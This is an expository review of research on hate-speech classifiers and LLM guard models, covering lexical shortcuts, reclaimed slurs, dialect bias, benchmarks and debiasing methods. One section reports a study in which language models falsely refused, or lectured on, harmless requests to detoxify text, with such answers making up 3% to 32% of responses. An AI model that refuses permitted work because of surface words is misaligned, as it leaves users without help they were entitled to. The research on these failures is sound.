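| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

AUC, also called AUROC, measures how well a system ranks hateful sentences above harmless ones, regardless of the score at which it starts flagging. PolyGuard has the best AUC even though it flags more harmless sentences than the word list does. It therefore usually scores hateful sentences higher than harmless ones, but starts flagging at too low a score for this task. With a higher threshold, it would probably flag many fewer harmless sentences but miss some hateful ones.

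The word list gives only a yes or no for each sentence, so its AUC equals its balanced accuracy. It caught 39.3% of the hateful sentences and left 47.3% of the harmless ones alone, which averages to 0.43, worse than random guessing. It caught implicit hate mainly through identity terms such as "gay" and "black", and the same words caused its false positives. Putting the common words back reduced the share of hateful sentences it missed to 45.7% but raised the share of harmless sentences it flagged to 70.2%.

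Sabadin and colleagues judged the systems against native speakers, comparing each system's AUC with the balanced accuracy of each annotator who had labelled the same sentences when the test suites were built. This comparison favours the systems, because AUC measures their whole ranking while the annotators had to make a single decision. Even so, in 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system scored reliably below the native speakers.

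| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The English standard is unusually high because HateCheck kept only sentences whose labels most annotators accepted, but 46 of the 50 pairings of a model with another language also fell short. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. The fourth is PolyGuard in Dutch.

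Average AUC barely changed between the small and large Qwen3Guard models in Arabic and Hindi, but rose from 0.65 to 0.81 across the other nine languages. The large model missed 63% of implicit hate in Arabic and 77% in Hindi. PolyGuard flagged 69% of harmless sentences in Arabic, a higher rate than in any other language, and also missed 16% of the implicit hate there.

The word list flagged none of the Hindi test sentences, harmless or hateful, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script and the sentences are in Latin script. It would still have ranked first in an audit that counted only false positives.

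### Is it still the words?

In English, the larger guard models do more than look for offensive words. They caught more than 90% of the implicit-hate sentences, which contain no slurs, profanity or open insults. For these models, Sabadin and colleagues' conclusion that all five systems decide largely on surface form goes further than the evidence.

The false positives are harder to explain. The small Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of the sentences that quote or refer to hate to oppose it, and 52% of the sentences with reclaimed slurs. It may have reacted to the words, but developers built all three guard models to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, which might treat a quoted threat as unsafe whatever the speaker's purpose. The two sets of sentences are also not matched pairs and differ in much more than a word or two. Changing one word at a time would show more clearly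 whether the words themselves trigger the flags.

Each language had only about 20 templates for implicit hate, which makes the differences between languages less precise. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the classifier and the guard models may have been trained on its sentences, which would favour them. Sabadin runs Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. Harding co-founded it and Kingston advises it, so all three would benefit if moderators came to distrust systems based on vocabulary. They tested no Tuteliq product, and other researchers can repeat the work because the test sentences and systems are public.

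Some guard models handle alarming words well when those words have a common harmless meaning. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) introduces a guard model called Arbiter, which wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest. These requests contain words such as "kill", as in killing a computer process. Arbiter's developers ran this test themselves, and it mostly covers words that people use harmlessly every day, which are easier to handle than slurs.

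Other models still miss hate. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as moderators, includes the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no offensive word. OLMo-2-7B let it through, while two other models of similar size flagged it. Among guard models, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the benchmark's harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

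### Telling a model who is speaking

A reclaimed slur is often hard to judge without knowing the speaker's identity. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested whether including this information in a language model's instructions helps. They made templates by removing the slur from 109 tweets by users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, then inserted each of eight slurs for LGBTQ+ people.

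Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each text would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and whether it would be harmful if the author did not. They called 15.5% of the texts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second, so the correct label for most texts depended on who wrote them.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, three language models that are now outdated. They first gave the models only the text and a definition of harm. Between 18% and 24% of the texts the models flagged were harmful according to the labels for group members. GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the harmful texts, but it flagged more than 80% of all texts.

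Telling the models that the author belonged to the group helped only a little. GPT-3.5's F1 score rose from about 0.30 to 0.39, and LLaMA 2's hardly changed. Giving them four worked examples, each with an explanation, helped more. The share of flagged texts that were harmful rose to 31% for GPT-3.5, 40% for LLaMA 2 and 32% for Mistral, but Mistral then missed most of the harmful texts.

Information about the author helped the models more when the author was an outsider. LLaMA 2 found 54% of the harmful texts without this information and 80% with it. The models were better at applying the rule that outsiders should not use a slur than the rule that group members often can.

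Some texts make it clear that the author belongs to the group, for example by calling it "us". Even on these texts, no model had an F1 score above 0.24 in any condition. The published rates suggest that only about 15 of these 464 texts were harmful, so low F1 scores are partly to be expected. But GPT-3.5 must have flagged roughly 280 of the 464 when it saw only the text. The original tweets were also a hard sample, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that the toxicity classifier Detoxify had scored as highly toxic.

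### Reclaimed slurs and newer models

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems, four general-purpose models and Perspective. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. The test set was the 300 posts from Chance's earlier study of annotators from targeted groups, which covered three slurs.

The researchers asked systems that could follow instructions to label each slur as reclaimed or derogatory. For the other systems, they counted a flag as "derogatory". They measured agreement with the annotators' majority label using Cohen's kappa. Across the three words, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was highest for "b***h". For the slur for Black people, kappa was negative for nearly every system and no higher than 0.04 for any.

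WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. This would be expected if it reacted only to the slur, but every post in the set contains one, so the test can't show whether WildGuard would have flagged the same posts without it. Its developers also built it to judge chatbot requests, not standalone posts.

The low agreement is partly due to the annotators, who often disagreed among themselves. They had also been asked to imagine an author from the targeted group, while the models apparently had to infer the author's identity.

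Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. F1 scores for recognising reclaimed use rose for four systems but fell for Llama 3.1 and a model called WildChat. "Reclamatory", a word from the new instructions, also became one of the most distinctive words in the models' explanations of why a slur was *derogatory*. The models repeated the vocabulary of the definitions but did not necessarily use it to tell the two uses apart.

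ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, was one of the four that improved. When the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language does not break the rules, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model may have separated the two slightly better, although Chance and Chang describe the drop as uniform and say it doesn't help the model tell them apart. The lower probabilities would also let more derogatory posts through.

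### Twitch's AutoMod

Tests on open models leave out the systems that platforms run. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these systems, AutoMod, on the live-streaming site Twitch. Twitch says AutoMod uses machine learning but doesn't publish the model. The researchers created private channels, set the filters for discrimination and slurs to their strictest level, and used chatbots to post more than 107,000 messages from four datasets in December 2024 and January 2025.

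| Messages | Hateful messages let through | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC, real social media posts | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate, written to fool classifiers | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen, machine-written and mostly implicit | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, real posts | 94% | 3% |
| All four | 78% | 16% |

These percentages are not estimates for ordinary Twitch chat, because two of the datasets focus on implicit hate and another is difficult by design. But the 81% for SBIC is striking because it covers only posts with the highest possible offensiveness rating.

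To find out what AutoMod reacted to, the researchers took 110 hateful SBIC posts that it had let through and checked that none contained a slur. They replaced the name of the group in each post with a slur for the same group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Since nothing else had changed, the slurs must have caused the blocks.

Blocking those posts was right, because they were hateful before and worse afterwards. To show that AutoMod also blocks harmless messages because of the words in them, the researchers chose 20 sensitive words or phrases that are not slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences containing them. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these sentences at its strictest setting and 89.5% at a milder one. Twitch's rules allow such words when the speaker's intent is clearly empowering or affectionate.

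The two experiments together are good evidence of a lexical shortcut. They don't show how often it affects real users, because the researchers picked phrases likely to cause errors and a language model wrote the sentences. A streamer can set AutoMod to allow a particular phrase, but that would also let hateful uses through.

AutoMod seems to assess each message separately. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones. But the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones, so even a system that used context would probably have made the same decisions. A better test would put the same message once after a friendly exchange and once after an argument.

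### When models refuse to rewrite hateful text

Word-based errors can also affect people who use a language model to reduce harm. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to remove the toxicity from texts while keeping their meaning. They counted every refusal as a mistake because the request is harmless, and they also counted answers that complied but added a moral lecture. Together, these made up about 3% to 32% of answers, depending on the model and dataset.

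The researchers then checked how many of the wrongly refused texts contained swear words. The share was about 50% for Davidson's dataset, 60% for the ParaDetox dataset and 20% for HateXplain. They concluded that swear words matter less than a text's overall toxicity.

These shares are hard to interpret without the share of *accepted* texts that contain swear words. Suppose a model receives 1,000 texts and refuses 100, of which 50 contain swear words. The conclusion depends on how many of the 900 accepted texts also contain swear words, as three cases show.

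| Accepted texts with swear words | Refusal rate with swear words | Refusal rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 900 | 50 of 140 (36%) | 50 of 860 (6%) |
| 450 of 900 | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| 810 of 900 | 50 of 860 (6%) | 50 of 140 (36%) |

Swear words make refusal six times as likely in the first case, make no difference in the second, and make refusal less likely in the third. Davidson's dataset may be closest to the third case, since nearly every tweet in it contains a slur or swear word, although the two counts come from different methods.

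Im and colleagues divided each target group's share of the refused texts by its share of the full dataset. Texts about nationality (1.63) and religion (1.49) were over-represented among the refused texts, while texts about gender (0.81) were under-represented. The same calculation for swear words would have shown whether they were over-represented too, but Im and colleagues did not report it. They give one figure that might help, 17.7% for HateXplain, but it is unclear whether it describes the whole dataset or only the refused texts.

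Their finding that refused texts had higher toxicity scores than average has a related weakness, because the scores came from Detoxify. Detoxify's own documentation warns that the tool rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). A high score may therefore partly reflect swearing, so the study can't cleanly separate swearing from toxicity.

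GPT-4o mini refused 11.8% of the HateXplain texts in English but only 1.1% after another model had translated them into Chinese. The meaning should have been roughly the same, so the English wording probably triggered many of the refusals, though translation may also have softened some of the texts.

### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models to label training data. If a model's labels depend on offensive words more than people's labels do, a classifier trained on them could rely more on those words than one trained on human labels.

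Dorn and colleagues made the most direct comparison by putting different slurs into the same sentences and calculating how much of the variation in scores depended on the choice of slur. It accounted for at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores when the model saw only the text, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels. The models gave their highest scores to the same three slurs, almost regardless of the sentence. The choice of slur had less effect on the models' scores when the researchers added information about the author, and less still when they added worked examples.

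By this measure, the models' judgments depended more on particular words than people's did. Part of the gap may come from noise in the human judgments. Only two people judged each text, and random differences between annotators reduce the share of variation that any word can explain. Every text contained a slur, so the result is only about which slur appears. The models are also several generations old.

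Newer studies show that labels from language models can be useful, but they don't show how closely those labels follow offensive words. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech in German TikTok comments. With 3,800 labels each, classifiers trained on a GPT model's labels did as well as those trained on human labels, or slightly better. Nearly 25,000 GPT labels cost about a tenth as much as the human labels, and with this larger set, three of the four classifiers did better than their human-trained counterparts. But if the test labels also follow offensive words, a classifier that relies on those words will score well.

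A model can't easily replace a varied group of annotators. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, used the Berkeley dataset, which records who gave each of its 136,000 labels. They had the language model Solar label the same posts, each time playing a person with the original annotator's age, gender, race and other traits. Across 1,950 combinations of annotator trait and targeted group, people's labels differed significantly in 900 and the model's in 65.

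Where both the model and people showed bias, the direction and strength of the model's bias were unrelated to those of people's (r = −0.11). The model's labels were more uniform, but that doesn't necessarily make them better, because they could all depend on the same word. Giorgi and colleagues did not measure whether they did.

To test any particular model, researchers could have people and the model label the same texts under the same rules, then calculate the odds ratio between listed words and the harmful label for each set of labels. Contrast pairs could then show whether any difference between the two ratios comes from errors.

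### The end of Perspective

Researchers relied on machine labels long before they used language models to produce them. Jigsaw's Perspective, launched in 2017, was free and easy to use, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. The company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will run until December 31, 2026, and then close. Jigsaw says there is less demand for a separate tool now that AI is more capable, and it will not help users move to a replacement.

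Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers tested it against other systems. In 50, they used it to measure toxicity in online discussions, in 61 to evaluate language models, and in 29 to remove toxic text from training data. The remaining 18 are critiques.

The last two uses can reinforce each other. Suppose developers remove every text that Perspective scores as toxic before they train a language model. Perspective gives high scores to many reclaimed slurs and much African American English, so the training data contains fewer harmless examples of both. If the developers then use Perspective to grade the model, the grades will not reveal the gap, because Perspective makes the same errors again. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this happened across the field, but they infer this from published practices and did not measure the size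 of the effect.

Jigsaw also sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. Perspective's results on HateCheck in 2020 and on Chance's posts in 2026 may therefore come from quite different models, and nobody will be able to check after the shutdown. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare new systems with its last version.

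The obvious replacements for Perspective have some of the same problems. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released. OpenAI's free moderation service can change without notice, as Perspective did. Guard models such as ShieldGemma let each user define harm, so a user can specify that reclaimed slurs are allowed. The model must still recognise a reclaimed slur, and Chance and Chang's results suggest that the models they tested often could not.

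## Reducing reliance on words, and what it costs

Developers who find that a model relies too heavily on certain words can change its training texts and labels, hide those words from it, or adjust the training process so that the words count for less. Most published tests of these methods used BERT or RoBERTa, so the scores are out of date, but newer models could show the same side effects.

### Adding the missing examples

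If a dataset has few harmless texts containing a certain word, the obvious remedy is to add some. Dixon and colleagues did this successfully for identity terms, using harmless passages from Wikipedia. But Wikipedia is a poor source of reclaimed slurs, so those examples have to come from the communities that use the slurs this way.

*SLAyiNG* shows how much work it takes to collect examples of queer slang in use. The team gathered 197,958 sentences from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, using a list of 695 queer slang terms. Their sources describe about 15% of the terms as slurs or potentially offensive. Most of the sentences use a term in an unrelated sense, such as "mother" to mean a parent, so someone has to sort them. The team tried using OpenAI's o3-mini for this, but it wrongly counted "you're a clever c***" as queer slang. They plan to have queer annotators check a sample, and hope to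 finish with at least 2,000 usable examples, about 1% of the sentences collected.

Hateful examples are easier to produce in bulk. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a system that uses 2,285 fictional personas to vary the hate speech that eight language models write about 34 identity groups. Tests on four outside benchmarks suggest that the texts are useful for training detectors. But extra hate speech cannot teach a model what a harmless use of a slur looks like, and texts full of slurs would strengthen the link between slurs and the hateful label.

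A language model can also edit existing examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) starts with the two-word phrases that best predict a label. A language model makes small changes to texts containing each phrase that keep the phrase but change the correct label, and other language models check the result. Each phrase then appears about equally often with conflicting labels.

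This method was designed for judging whether one sentence follows from another. For hate speech, the editor might turn an attack containing a slur into a victim's account of the attack. Such pairs would be valuable, but a dataset in which half of the texts containing a slur are harmless would misrepresent how people use most slurs.

### Writing texts to fool the model

Researchers can also choose which examples to add based on a model's mistakes. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) began with a RoBERTa model trained on 11 existing datasets, including Davidson's and Founta's. Twenty trained annotators wrote hateful and harmless texts intended to fool it, and immediately saw how it classified each one. The researchers then retrained the model with the new texts and asked the annotators to fool the new version.

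They did this four times and collected 41,255 texts, 54% of them hateful. From the second round on, half of the texts were edited versions of the other half, with opposite labels. An annotator might change the target of an attack from Black people to the local council, or quote the attack to criticise it.

| Round | Hateful texts that fooled the model | Harmless texts that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
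| 1 | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The model probably improved more than the table shows, because the annotators also got better at fooling it. Among the common types of hate, subtle hostility remained the hardest for the models to detect. Annotators' examples of it fooled the models 46% of the time over the last three rounds, compared with 18% for threats.

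On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth. The second model, however, correctly classified 91% of the hateful sentences but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share than the first model. This drop probably occurred because 65% of the first-round texts were hateful and the researchers repeated them five times in the training data. After the later rounds, which had equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, the fourth model correctly classified 93% of the harmless sentences.

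That result doesn't show that the fourth model could recognise reclaimed slurs. Only about 80 of HateCheck's roughly 1,160 harmless sentences test them, so a model could get all of those wrong and still classify 93% of the harmless sentences correctly. The test also suited the model, because Vidgen and colleagues had told second-round annotators to exploit weaknesses much like the ones HateCheck covers. On the texts from the final round, the fourth model's average F1 score was 0.76.

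The method also took four months and required a live system for testing texts and experts to review disputed labels. The model's scores dropped substantially when the researchers tested it on texts by people whose work was not in its training data, which shows that it had learned some of the annotators' habits.

### Filtering and relabelling

Automatic methods promise to repair an existing dataset without new writing. Zhou and colleagues tested several on Founta's tweets, using RoBERTa.

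Some of the methods discard texts that are too easy to classify. AFLite removes texts that very simple classifiers get right, on the theory that these classifiers must be relying on surface patterns. DataMaps sorts texts by how confidently a model predicts their labels during training. Zhou and colleagues used DataMaps to keep only the hardest third.

Another method, Learned-Mixin, keeps all the texts but trains two classifiers together. A simple one uses only how often the listed words occur, while RoBERTa uses the whole tweet. Training reduces the error of their combined prediction, and RoBERTa can do little to reduce it by learning what the word counts already predict. After training, the researchers discard the simple classifier and use RoBERTa alone.

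| Method | Accuracy | Harmless tweets with swear words flagged | Harmless tweets with slurs flagged | Harmless tweets with identity terms flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.2% | 64.7% | 12 of 14 | 10.2% |
| AFLite | 93.9% | 68.0% | 12 of 14 | 11.3% |
| Hardest third | 94.5% | 62.0% | 12 of 14 | 6.3% |
| Learned-Mixin | 90.4% | 44.6% | 10 of 14 | 11.2% |

The counts for slurs are calculated from the published percentages, and 14 tweets are too few to compare the methods. For swear words, only Learned-Mixin made a large difference, but it lowered accuracy by almost four points. Its F1 score on tweets with swear words fell from 97 to 90 even though it flagged fewer harmless ones, so it must have missed more toxic ones.

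Filtering the dataset down to its hardest third lowered the correlation between swear words and the toxic label from 0.67 to 0.58. But the model trained on the easiest third, where the correlation was 0.77, flagged slightly fewer harmless tweets with swear words than the model trained on the hardest third. Someone who audited only the filtered data would therefore have wrongly expected the model trained on the hardest third to flag fewer of these tweets.

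None of these methods did much to reduce dialect bias. With ordinary training, RoBERTa flagged 16.8% of harmless tweets in African American English. A version of Learned-Mixin aimed at dialect reduced this to 16.1%, and training on the hardest third of the data reduced it to 13.7%.

This happens because the methods treat the labels as correct. If annotators marked a friendly tweet as abusive because they misread the dialect, training still rewards the model for calling it abusive. Filtering for hard examples may even be more likely to keep such a tweet, because a wrong label is hard to predict. The test labels come from the same source, so a model that judges such a tweet correctly is scored as wrong.

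Zhou and colleagues therefore tried changing the labels. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rewrite toxic tweets in African American English as white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the rewritten tweet as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless too. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

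A model trained on the new labels flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in the dialect, the lowest rate of any method. The researchers also ran the models on 12,000 tweets whose authors had stated their race. These tweets have no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

| Training | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Gap |
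|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 points |
| Hardest third | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 points |
| Relabelled | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 points |

Relabelling helped most, but more than two-thirds of the gap remained. The procedure is also riskier than these figures show. In one example, GPT-3 replaced a reclaimed slur with "guy", removing an offensive word as well as the dialect. If it softened a real attack in the same way, the procedure would relabel the attack as harmless. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice and recommend annotators who speak the dialect.

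Niaouri and colleagues' rule, which gives a text the label that its highest-scoring word usually has, produced mixed results. In one version, the F1 score rose from 77 to 87 on the HatEval dataset but fell from 78 to 64 on posts from the forum Stormfront. Even the gains are hard to interpret, because if the rule changed the test labels too, a classifier that relies on single words would score higher without getting better at recognising harm.

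### Masking words that predict by accident

Ramponi and Tonelli hid words from the model without changing the labels. They chose the words they had judged "spurious" from their ranking across four platforms, which gives less weight to items like "RT" that matter on only one. They divided the spurious words into identity terms, such as "Muslim", and other accidental words, such as "people". They did not hide slurs or profanity.

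They then compared two ways of hiding the words in the training texts. *Removal* deletes them, and *masking* replaces them all with one special token that never appears in the test texts. They reasoned that deleting a word may lead the model to rely more on the words around it, while masking can let the model learn the association with the token instead, where it won't affect predictions on the test texts.

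The table shows results for BERT trained on Founta's tweets and tested on Stormfront posts. The false positives are harmless posts that contain an identity term.

| Change to the training tweets | False positives | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 67.7 |
| Identity terms removed | 21.7% | 67.0 |
| Identity terms masked | 11.6% | 63.1 |
| Other accidental words removed | 54.2% | 65.8 |
| Other accidental words masked | 36.9% | 67.1 |

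Masking identity terms reduced false positives in all 16 combinations of training and test platform, in some cases to a third of their former level. It also lowered the F1 score in 14 of the 16. Part of that loss may come from removing useful information, since posts on a white-supremacist forum that mention a minority are more likely than others to be hateful.

Removing the other accidental words made the problem worse in this example, perhaps because the model then relied more on identity terms. Masking identity terms had mixed effects across the platforms. Neither technique addresses reclaimed slurs, because both leave slurs in the text. Masking slurs as well would hide the difference between "you're a plumber" and the same sentence with a slur in place of "plumber".

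### Penalising a word's influence

A penalty during training can reduce a word's influence while leaving the word in place. Training normally adjusts a model to make a single number, the *loss*, as small as possible. The loss is high when the model's predictions are far from the labels. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, added a second part to it:

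L = L′ + α × Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the ordinary loss. The sum covers every word *w* in the text that is on a list of 25 identity terms. The word's influence, φ(w), is how much the model's score for hate drops on average when the word is hidden and the words around it are replaced by other plausible ones. α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.1, a word with an influence of 3 adds 0.9 to the loss, while one with an influence of 0.5 adds only 0.025, so reducing large influences lowers the loss most.

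Varying the surrounding words is meant to isolate a word's own contribution to the score. The model can still learn that "Muslims" followed by a particular accusation is hateful, as long as "Muslims" alone does not raise the score.

Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Gab and also ran it on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention the listed groups. They assumed that the articles contain no hate speech except in quotations.

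| Method | Hateful Gab posts found | F1 score on Gab | Articles classified as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 66.8% | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Identity terms removed | 60.1% | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 69.4% | 66.7 | 90.1% |

With the stronger penalty, the model flagged about as few articles as it did with the identity terms removed, but found more of the hateful posts. The weaker penalty raised the F1 score and the share of articles classified as harmless, though the gain in F1 was smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

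Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment with the original code. On Gab data, all the BERT scores were lower than published, both with and without the penalty, but the weaker penalty still raised the F1 score from 60 to 64 and the share of articles classified as harmless from 70% to 75%. On Stormfront data, that share fell from 92% to 91%, whereas the original study had reported a rise from 92% to 95%. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the dataset, and may be small where ordinary BERT already makes few mistakes.

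The penalty also changed which other words had the most influence. In the Gab model, "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in a ranking of words by influence, and "infection" rose 2,556. Kennedy and colleagues take rises like this as a sign that the model had learned to detect dehumanising language. But "stayed" rose 5,606 places, and it is hard to see why that word would indicate hate.

The list did not include slurs, and an anti-Black slur remained the most influential word. Adding slurs to the list would be a questionable fix, because the penalty pushes a word's own influence towards zero in every text. A slur should have less influence in a friendly message than in an attack, but its influence should seldom be zero.

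### Spreading a model's attention

A penalty for listed words also fails when the list is incomplete. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) proposed a penalty that needs no list. In each layer, BERT builds a new representation of every word by combining information from the words in the text. *Attention weights* determine how much each word contributes. If the representation of "girl" draws almost entirely on "girl" itself, the model is barely using the context.

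*Entropy* measures how evenly the weights are spread:

H = −Σ a × log(a)

Here each *a* is the share of attention given to one word. In a four-word text, a word that gives itself 97% of the attention and each of the others 1% has an entropy of about 0.17. One that gives every word 25% has an entropy of 1.39, the maximum for four words. The researchers averaged this over all the words in a text and included it in the loss:

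L = L′ − α × Σ H(layer)

The sum covers every layer of the model. Because of the minus sign, training now rewards the model for spreading its attention more widely.

The researchers compared this with Kennedy's penalty on English tweets labelled for misogyny. They also used invented sentences about women, half hateful and half harmless, calculated AUROC separately for each word for women, and then averaged the results.

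| Method | AUROC on invented sentences | F1 score on real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 71.0 | 69.6 |
| Penalty on listed words | 78.1 | 57.4 |
| The same, without "woman" and "women" on the list | 68.6 | 51.1 |
| Wider attention | 80.1 | 70.9 |

Leaving just two relevant words off the list cancelled the benefit of the penalty. The wider-attention model also correctly classified some tweets with swear words and slurs that the other two models misclassified, including one whose author used a sexist slur while describing her own depression.

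Results on the other datasets were weaker. In Italian, AUROC on the invented sentences rose from 47.3 to 48.6, still below the 50 expected from random guessing. The third dataset, of English tweets about various groups, is 88% hateful. The new model's F1 score for hate was 91.9, lower than the 93.8 it would get by flagging every tweet. On a balanced set of invented sentences, its average F1 score over both classes fell from 50 to 40, while AUROC rose from 69 to 74. It ranked the sentences better than before but flagged far too many of them.

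Wider attention doesn't guarantee that the model uses the right context. In a message with a reclaimed slur, the important evidence may be a single word such as "us", and a model could spread its attention over the whole sentence without giving that word extra weight. Low attention entropy is still useful as a diagnostic because it can reveal words that nobody thought to list. Attanasio and colleagues found slurs this way, but also "girls", "shut" and "okay".

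### A new pattern in place of the old one

Avoiding offensive words when building a dataset can give models a different shortcut. In 2022, Michael Wiegand and colleagues collected implicit hate by searching Twitter for sentences in which a negative verb follows the name of a group, such as "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms". The search used neutral names for four groups (gay people, Jews, Muslims and women), and no slurs. This method finds implicit hate efficiently, but nearly all the examples have the same grammatical form.

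In *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (2025), Parent, Georgiades and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on this collection can recognise implicit hate in other forms. They needed a more varied test set and describe how they made one in *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups* (2025). Five annotators reread 798 tweets that AbuseEval labels as implicitly abusive. By majority vote, they judged that 395 attack an identity group, 393 are abusive in another way and 10 are not abusive. Agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.54), partly because many of the tweets were replies and the annotators couldn't see the conversation.

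The researchers trained three kinds of simple classifier.

| F1 score | Support vector machine | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on the single-form collection | 74.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| Tested on varied tweets | 53.2 | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| Varied tweets about the same four groups | 58.3 | 52.4 | 65.3 |
| Varied tweets, after adding some to the training data | 64.5 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

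Scores fell by 15 to 21 points on the varied tweets. Different target groups explain only part of the drop, since scores were still well below the original ones on tweets about the same four groups. The drop also didn't come from using other kinds of abuse as the negative examples. When the researchers replaced those with non-abusive tweets, two of the three classifiers did even worse.

Parent and colleagues conclude that the single sentence form caused most of the problem. But the two collections also have different annotators and definitions, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sentence form. For example, the varied set counts political parties and professions as identity groups, which brings in different vocabulary. Researchers could separate the effects of grammar and vocabulary by rewriting the same hateful statements in several forms. Language models might also handle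 the change better than these classifiers did.

As the last row of the table shows, adding a fifth of the varied tweets to the training data recovered most of the loss for two classifiers and about half for the third. Vidgen's team had a similar problem when annotators wrote many statements that differed only in the group they named. These were easy for the model to classify, so the team banned such templates after the second round. A developer who removes one shortcut should therefore look for others, including those that don't depend on particular words. UNMASK, the search tool built by Ravuru and Srivastava, also proposes patterns in the structure of a text and in how its parts relate.

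### Giving offensive words more weight

Niaouri and colleagues take the opposite approach and make the model study predictive words more closely. They do this in *pre-training*, before the model learns to assign labels. At this stage BERT sees texts with some of the words hidden and learns to guess them from the context. The usual loss treats every hidden word alike. The new one is a weighted average:

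L = Σ (weight of word × −log p) / number of hidden words

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct word. The weight is higher for words strongly associated with particular labels, so the model is penalized more for a bad guess about a slur than for one about "table".

Training a model to guess hidden slurs does not necessarily teach it to treat every slur as a sign of harm. To guess the word, the model must learn the contexts in which it appears, which can include a threat, a complaint about racism or a joke between friends. Knowing these contexts well might later help the model tell them apart, which it could not learn to do if it never saw the word.

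Across 13 datasets, the weighted loss gave better average results than pre-training without weights, and BERT did best with 25% of the words hidden. But these results come from ordinary test texts in the same datasets, where relying on slurs and swear words often improves the score. The reported results do not separate out harmless texts that contain offensive words, so the method could have produced more false positives without lowering its score. Testing on contrast pairs would show whether it did.

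### Remedies for language-model moderators

A platform that moderates with a language model can change its written instructions without retraining it. Chance and Chang saw a side effect of this with ShieldGemma, which became more lenient towards derogatory uses of slurs as well as reclaimed ones.

Some guard models give platforms little to adjust. Llama Guard 3 labels a text safe or unsafe and assigns unsafe text to a hazard category. Chance and Chang found that it put nearly all the posts it flagged under "hate", whether annotators had judged the slur reclaimed or derogatory, so a platform can't use those categories to find the false positives.

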